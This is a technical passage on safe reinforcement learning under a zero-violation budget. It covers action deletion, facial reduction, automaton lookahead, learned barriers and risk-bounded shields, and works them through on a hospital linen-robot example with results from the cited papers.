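Sootla and colleagues set the budget for all three methods to the average cost of unconstrained TRPO, about 20, rather than to zero. TRPO-Lagrangian and the PID controller met their constraint with mean costs of 16.65 and 13.72, averaged over many clean runs and some that cost 50 or more. Sauté had to keep each run below about 20, and apparently the practical way to do that was to avoid the hazard, which would explain its mean cost of 0.22.

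Even Sauté exceeded the budget in at least one run. Its 99th percentile cost is zero, so at most 1 run in 100 had any cost. Since the mean is 0.22, those runs must have had an average cost of at least 22, which is above the budget.

The infinite penalty is less suitable for tasks that never end. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) also tracks accumulated cost in the state, but replaces the penalty with a bounded difference of potentials. This makes it possible to prove bounds on both lost reward and total violation, although the method isn't designed to satisfy the constraint almost surely.

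### Whether "never" can mean "almost never"

Some researchers hold that any positive δ is incompatible with a rule that forbids all violations. Sootla and colleagues argue that a 0.99 probability of landing a plane safely may not be good enough, and that the ideal is 1. According to *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), budgets on cumulative cost are often unsuitable for safety-critical uses because they allow violations up to a set amount.

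Others argue that zero violations are unattainable in a noisy world. The same 2022 paper calls safety at every step an ambitious goal and aims only to achieve it with high probability. *Resilient Control* (2020) deals with disruptions so extreme that a system can keep operating only if its requirements change. Sootla and colleagues concede that almost-sure safety can be too restrictive for some applications.

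Much of this dispute depends on the environment. In the building with a safe back corridor, noise does not force anyone to accept δ = 0.001. Choosing it means accepting one unwashed entry for every 200 units of extra return, which a hospital can reasonably refuse. With the charging point beside the ward door, every policy exceeds a budget of zero, so that budget cannot distinguish a risk of 0.001 from a risk of 0.5. Even there, a hospital that refuses to trade safety for return can ask for the lowest achievable risk first and the highest return second, without choosing a δ.

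## Removing the actions that can lead to a violation

A designer can enforce a budget of zero without a multiplier by deleting every action that could lead to a violation, which leaves an unconstrained MDP. This is similar to using the viability kernel in deterministic systems. The deletion depends only on the costs and on which transitions are possible, not on the rewards or on how likely a violation is.

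### The deletion procedure

With d = 0, the budget inequality in the linear program is Σ q(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ 0. Neither the visits q nor the costs c can be negative, so every term of the sum must be zero:

q(s, a) = 0 whenever c(s, a) > 0.

A policy that meets the budget therefore never uses a state-action pair with a positive expected cost. Deleting these pairs may leave some state s without any actions. The visits to s then add up to zero, and its balance equation becomes

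0 = ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) q(s′, a′).

No term on the right can be negative, so each of them is zero. No run can start in s, and a safe policy cannot use any pair that might lead there. This gives a procedure:

1. Delete every pair with a positive expected cost.
2. Delete every pair that can lead to a state with no actions left.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

If a possible starting state loses all its actions, no policy meets the budget. Otherwise, the remaining actions cause no violation and lead only to states that still have actions, so a policy is safe if and only if it takes only these actions.

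To run the procedure on the linen robot, suppose that beside the ward door it can only walk on or enter the ward.

| Product state | Action | Expected cost | When the procedure deletes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, unwashed | Back corridor | 0 | Never |
| Start, unwashed | Shortcut | 0 | Step 2 |
| Ward door, unwashed | Walk on | 0.01 | Step 1 |
| Ward door, unwashed | Enter the ward | 1 | Step 1 |
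| Ward door, washed | Enter the ward | 0 | Never |

The robot is left with the back corridor, which gives a return of 8. It can still enter the ward after washing, because the automaton's state is part of the product state.

The result would be the same if people jostled the robot in 1 run in 10,000, although the threshold multiplier would rise from 200 to 20,000. The procedure also solves the adjustable-speed problem, where no finite multiplier is enough, by deleting every speed above zero and leaving the slowest crawl. In the variant with the lift, it finds the optimum of 8 despite the duality gap.

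Deletion also solves the problem with softmax policies. If the network computes probabilities only for the remaining actions, the deleted ones have a probability of exactly zero. Exploration noise is harmless too, as long as the robot draws its random actions from the same reduced list.

### Facial reduction

Borwein and Wolkowicz developed a general version of this procedure for convex problems that lack regularity conditions. It applies to conic programs, in which a feasible point must satisfy linear equations and lie in a given cone. In a linear program, the cone consists of all vectors without negative entries. Slater's condition then requires a feasible point in the cone's interior, where every entry is positive. With a zero budget, no such point exists if any action is unsafe, because that action's entry in q must be zero.

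Facial reduction replaces the cone with its smallest face that contains all feasible points. As *Amenable cones* (2017) explains, this leaves the feasible set unchanged and makes Slater's condition hold on the face. For a linear program, choosing a face means fixing some variables at zero, so the reduction deletes state-action pairs, including those that no safe policy can reach. A policy that takes every remaining action with positive probability then has a positive entry for every remaining pair.

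Removing the actions that can lead to a violation leaves only policies with a cost of exactly zero, so the designer can drop the cost constraint even though the removal does not create a safety margin.

According to *The many faces of degeneracy in conic optimization* (2017), linear programs need at most one reduction step, while other conic programs can need many more. *On the Singularity Degree of Shor Relaxations for 0-1 Programs* (2026) adds that a feasible linear program needs none if Slater's condition holds and exactly one otherwise. The deletion procedure may take several passes because each pass looks at one equation at a time. A reduction step can combine them all. Give each state a weight W(s), subtract the weighted balance equations from twice the cost equation, and the result is

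Σ q(s, a) [2c(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) W(s′) − W(s)] = −Σ ρ(s) W(s).

A suitable weight is the lowest cost any policy can achieve from s, computed with a discount factor slightly below γ. The right side is then zero in a feasible problem. The brackets are zero for safe pairs and positive for every pair the procedure would delete, so a single equation rules out all the unsafe pairs. In the robot example, W is 0.01 when the robot is at the door unwashed and 0 at the start. With γ = 1, the bracket is 0.01 for taking the shortcut, 0.01 for walking on, 1.99 for entering the ward and 0 for the corridor.

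A smaller model is also quicker to solve. In *Motion Planning with Safety Constraints and High-Level Task Specifications*, Feyzabadi and Carpin (2015) shrank a product MDP by removing states that could play no part in reaching the goal. In their largest example, this cut the linear program from 4,182 to 2,935 variables and the solution time from 373 to 83 seconds. They did not delete unsafe actions, but doing so would shrink the program in the same way.

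### Looking one step ahead in the automaton

Quint and colleagues recommend blocking actions when the limit is zero. Each time the agent proposes an action, the program works out which automaton state would follow. If that is a violation state, the agent has to propose its next-best action, and so on until one is permitted.

One step of lookahead is enough if the program can predict the automaton's next symbol from the current state and the proposed action, and if every state the agent can reach has at least one action that avoids a violation. No state then runs out of actions, so the deletion procedure would stop after its first step. Under the rule against dithering in Atari games, for example, an agent that has just moved left, right and left must not move right, but it may do anything else.

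Quint and colleagues measured no violations in any of the eight combinations of game and rule when blocking was on during evaluation. The effect on the score depended on the rule. In Breakout, an ordinary agent scored 272. The agent scored 302 under the rule against moving in the same direction four times in a row, and 218 under the rule requiring the paddle to stay close to the ball.

Violations returned in seven of the eight combinations when blocking was active only during training. In Space Invaders, the agent broke the four-in-a-row rule 14.62 times per 100 steps, compared with 10.88 for the ordinary agent. Training probably gave the agent no incentive to stop proposing forbidden moves, since blocking had always intercepted them.

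Quint and colleagues point out that their agents always had a permitted action, and that longer lookahead might be necessary otherwise. *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints* describes such a case. One robot must deliver each item to a buffer within five steps of picking it up. The buffer holds a single item, and a second robot empties it. If the first robot picks up an item while the buffer is full and the second then breaks down, the first may be unable to deliver on time, and by then blocking actions can no longer prevent the violation.

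The remedy comes from supervisory control theory, which studies how to restrict a system by disabling some of its events. If an uncontrollable event can break a specification, a supervisor can enforce at most the largest part of the specification that no such event can break. In the example, the first robot may pick up an item only while the buffer is empty. Repeatedly deleting actions likewise moves the prohibition back to the last point at which the agent still has a safe choice.

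For the linen robot, lookahead in the automaton blocks deliberate entry to the ward but not the shortcut. Passing the door normally produces the symbol "other", and the automaton's transition table doesn't show that people might push the robot inside, so the designer has to know this about the building or the robot has to learn it.

### Learning which actions to delete

Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, learn the deletions from a damage signal D, which is 1 if a step causes a violation and 0 otherwise. Their barrier function B(s, a) is 0 if some policy can avoid all violations after action a in state s, and −∞ if none can. It satisfies the Bellman equation

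B(s, a) = E[log(1 − D) + max over a′ of B(s′, a′)].

The logarithm is 0 after a safe step and −∞ after a violation. If a violation is possible, the expectation is −∞, however unlikely the violation is. If the next state offers no safe action, even the best action there has a barrier of −∞.

The algorithm starts with B = 0 everywhere and every action allowed. At each step it does the following:

1. Choose an allowed action, usually the one with the highest estimated return.
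2. Observe the next state s′ and the damage D.
3. Add log(1 − D) plus the largest B(s′, a′) to B(s, a).
4. If B(s, a) is now −∞, remove a from the allowed actions in s.
5. If no allowed action is left in the current state, end the episode before any damage occurs.

This applies the deletion procedure to experience instead of a model. It has no multiplier or step size for safety, and an action deleted after a violation is never restored.

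Castellano and colleagues tested the algorithm in a small maze where hitting a wall counted as a violation. The shortest path led through a narrow corridor where two of the four actions hit a wall. They trained 1,000 agents with this algorithm and 1,000 with ordinary Q-learning, a standard method for estimating the return of each action. Both groups learned to reach the goal at a similar speed. Violations levelled off with the barrier but continued under ordinary Q-learning, where random exploration kept choosing actions already valued at −∞. Moves in the maze had fixed outcomes, so one try was enough to identify an unsafe action.

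Unsafe actions take longer to detect when outcomes are random. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) shows that a learner needs an average of 1/μ tries to detect an action with violation probability μ, and that it never discards a safe action. Suppose the linen robot already knows from its automaton not to enter the ward deliberately. If it keeps taking the shortcut, it has its first breach after 100 trips on average, and then deletes "walk on" and the shortcut. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, the first breach takes 10,000 trips on average, but the robot still has only one, compared with 8 million breaches under dual ascent with a step size of 0.05.

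This speed depends on the limit being zero, because at a positive limit a single violation does not prove that an action is too risky. For positive limits, the same paper uses a statistical test that needs repeated observations and sometimes discards a safe action.

A robot that learns from damage must still break the rule at least once. Castellano and colleagues acknowledge that a learner without a model cannot avoid unsafe events during training. These events can happen in a simulator instead of the hospital, but only if the simulator includes the jostling.

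### How many samples reveal what is possible

Earlier, an example with two buildings showed that no fixed number of runs can rule out an arbitrarily rare breach. That changes if the designer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least some μ > 0. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, prove that

(1/μ) · log(2S²A/δ)

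samples of each state-action pair then reveal all possible transitions with probability at least 1 − δ, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The learner needs a simulator that it can start in any state.

The linen robot's automaton is known, so the learner only needs to sample each of the four actions in each of the 50 locations. With μ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 1,450 samples per location-action pair, or 290,000 in total. The number grows as 1/μ and does not depend on the length of a run or on how precisely the learner must estimate the return.

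The paper covers a broader problem, in which a run may contain at most Δ violations with probability 1. Its central quantity is the smallest allowance k(s, a) that makes an action safe:

k(s, a) = max over possible s′ of [1 if the step can cause damage, otherwise 0, + min over a′ of k(s′, a′)].

For Δ = 0, the safe actions are those with k = 0, which are exactly the actions left after deletion. The formula depends on which transitions are possible but not on their probabilities, so a model with inaccurate probabilities is good enough if it includes every possible transition and no impossible ones.

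### Shields that accept some risk

RECREG, by Goodall and Belardinelli, works on the product of an environment and an automaton but requires violations to be sufficiently unlikely rather than impossible. It trains a task policy to collect reward and a backup policy to minimize the probability of a violation. When the task policy proposes an action, the shield checks how likely a violation would be if the agent took that action and then followed the backup policy. If this risk is below the current step's threshold, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy acts.

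The thresholds for all steps add up to at most ε. If the backup policy's risk is below ε at the start and the shield checks actions correctly, the total violation probability is at most ε, whatever the task policy proposes. RECREG has three ways to check an action:

| Mode | How the shield finds the risk | When the guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | From known transition probabilities | From the first episode |
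| Model-based | From a model estimated by counting transitions | With high probability, after enough visits to every pair |
| Model-free | From a learned probability of violation within H steps | After the estimates have converged |

The theory assumes that if an action's risk reaches the threshold, it does so within some finite number of steps H. For instance, a car that is too close to an obstacle to stop in time crashes soon afterwards.

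RECREG requires ε to be greater than zero, so it does not cover a zero budget. It allows an action only if its risk is strictly below the threshold. With thresholds of zero, no action would qualify, and the backup policy would act at every step without regard to reward. Allowing actions whose risk equals the threshold would fix this in exact mode and turn the shield into the deletion procedure.

The model-based mode needs more data as ε shrinks, because it has to estimate probabilities accurately. The required number of visits to each pair grows as (H/ε′)² S, where ε′ is smaller than the step's threshold. For 50 locations, H = 10 and ε′ = 0.001, that is 5 billion visits, ignoring constants and logarithms. By comparison, finding out which transitions are possible takes about 1,450 samples if μ = 0.01.

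For the linen robot, any ε up to 0.01 gives the same policy as a budget of zero. RECREG checks each action separately, so it blocks the shortcut every time instead of allowing it in a tenth of runs. But if the shortcut's risk were 1 in 10,000, a threshold of 0.001 would allow it in every run.

Goodall and Belardinelli compared the exact mode with ProbShield, another shield that knows the transition probabilities. The table gives the average return and then the share of safe episodes.

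| Task | Required share | RECREG | ProbShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4, 0.951 | −26.0, 0.990 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.933, 0.978 |
| Colour bomb | 0.99 | 26.3, 0.997 | 19.0, 0.985 |
| Mini Pacman | 0.99 | 0.995, 0.997 | 0.966, 0.993 |

RECREG earned more reward in all four tasks. It fell short on safety only in media streaming, by about the size of the reported error. None of the tasks required a share of 1.

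*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) deals with transition probabilities that the designer knows only within a range. The shield gives the agent an allowance p for the probability of a violation. Whenever the agent acts, it assigns a new allowance to each possible next state, and the average of these must not exceed the current allowance, even under the worst probabilities in the ranges. The agent may randomise its actions, so with p = 0.001 and exactly known transition probabilities, the linen robot could again take the shortcut in a tenth of its runs.

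The safety theorem also holds at p = 0 if the shield's upper bound on the risk is zero at the start. The allowance must then stay at zero in every state the agent might reach, and with an exact risk bound this again means deleting every action that can lead to a violation. But the theorem that guarantees a nearly optimal return requires the risk bound at the start to be strictly below p. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume this safety margin to keep a denominator from being zero, and the margin cannot exist at p = 0 because risk is never negative.

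Data are a bigger obstacle at p = 0. The ranges are estimated from samples, so a transition that never occurs in the sample still has an upper limit above zero. In the robot's building, 1,000 samples without a jostle leave an upper limit of about 0.013 on the probability of one, with 95 per cent confidence in all the ranges together. The worst case then includes jostling everywhere, so no action is safe. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designer knows which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has a known minimum probability. If that minimum is 0.01, about 1,300 samples that all end in the same place are enough to rule out a second outcome.

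The experiments covered two variants each of media streaming, colour bomb and Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair. The robust shield met the required safety level whenever there was enough data to construct one, and returns rose with more data. A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often fell short of the required safety level with small and moderate samples. Each evaluation had only 15 episodes, which is too few to detect rare violations, so the proof remains the main evidence that the robust shields are safe.

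The 95 per cent is confidence in the model, not the allowed violation probability. At p = 0, the theorem guarantees that the agent never breaks the rule only if the ranges contain the true probabilities.

### A limit of zero on the lowest safety reading

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) also filters actions at a limit of zero, but zero there is a threshold on a safety signal. An automaton supplies a safety condition for each stage of a task, and the signal is positive while the condition holds and negative when the agent violates it. A network learns the expected lowest value of this signal over the rest of the run. The agent chooses the most rewarding action among those for which this expected value is above zero.

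Using the lowest signal in a run, rather than the sum, prevents a long safe stretch from offsetting a violation in the same run. But averaging over runs still lets safe runs offset runs with violations. If the signal is +1 for safe steps and −1 for violations, the linen robot's shortcut, which has a 1% chance of a violation, has a value of 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. With a limit of zero, the filter would allow any action with a violation probability below one half. It is strict only if the outcome of each action is certain, or if the designer raises the limit close to 1, the value of a completely safe run.

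In a finite MDP, the learned values converge to the optimal ones under suitable step sizes. Manganaris and colleagues say that the final policy then incurs no violations if that is possible, but the shortcut contradicts this for random environments.

Training on the lowest reading worked much better than training on a sum of costs. On simulated navigation tasks with safety rules, agents succeeded in 75.4 per cent of episodes, compared with 4.6 per cent for a version that predicted total cost, using the best of four cost limits. Success required both reaching the goals and staying safe, so a failed episode did not necessarily involve a violation. Manganaris and colleagues argue that predicting whether a run will ever become unsafe is easier than predicting how much cost it will accumulate.

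### When every action carries some risk

Deletion removes every action that can lead to a violation, however unlikely the violation is. Suppose somebody in the back corridor could also push the robot into the ward, with a probability of 1 in a billion per run. The starting state would then lose both of its actions, and the procedure would report that the problem is infeasible.

A designer can leave such events out of the model, but this brings back a positive budget. If the omitted transitions have a total probability of at most 1 in a million per step, they add a risk of up to 0.001 over a run of 1,000 steps. The learner can't trade this risk for reward, as it could with an explicit budget, because the model doesn't include the risk. But for the same reason, the learner doesn't try to avoid it, and may happen to choose a route where it is high.

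The alternative is to delete every action that raises the risk above the lowest achievable level. When the charging point is beside the ward door, the back corridor keeps the risk at the unavoidable 0.001, while the shortcut raises it to about 0.011, so the robot deletes the shortcut and maximises its return using the remaining actions. This method requires the transition probabilities, not just a list of possible transitions. If those probabilities are estimated, two equally safe actions will rarely appear exactly equal, so the designer must again choose a tolerance.
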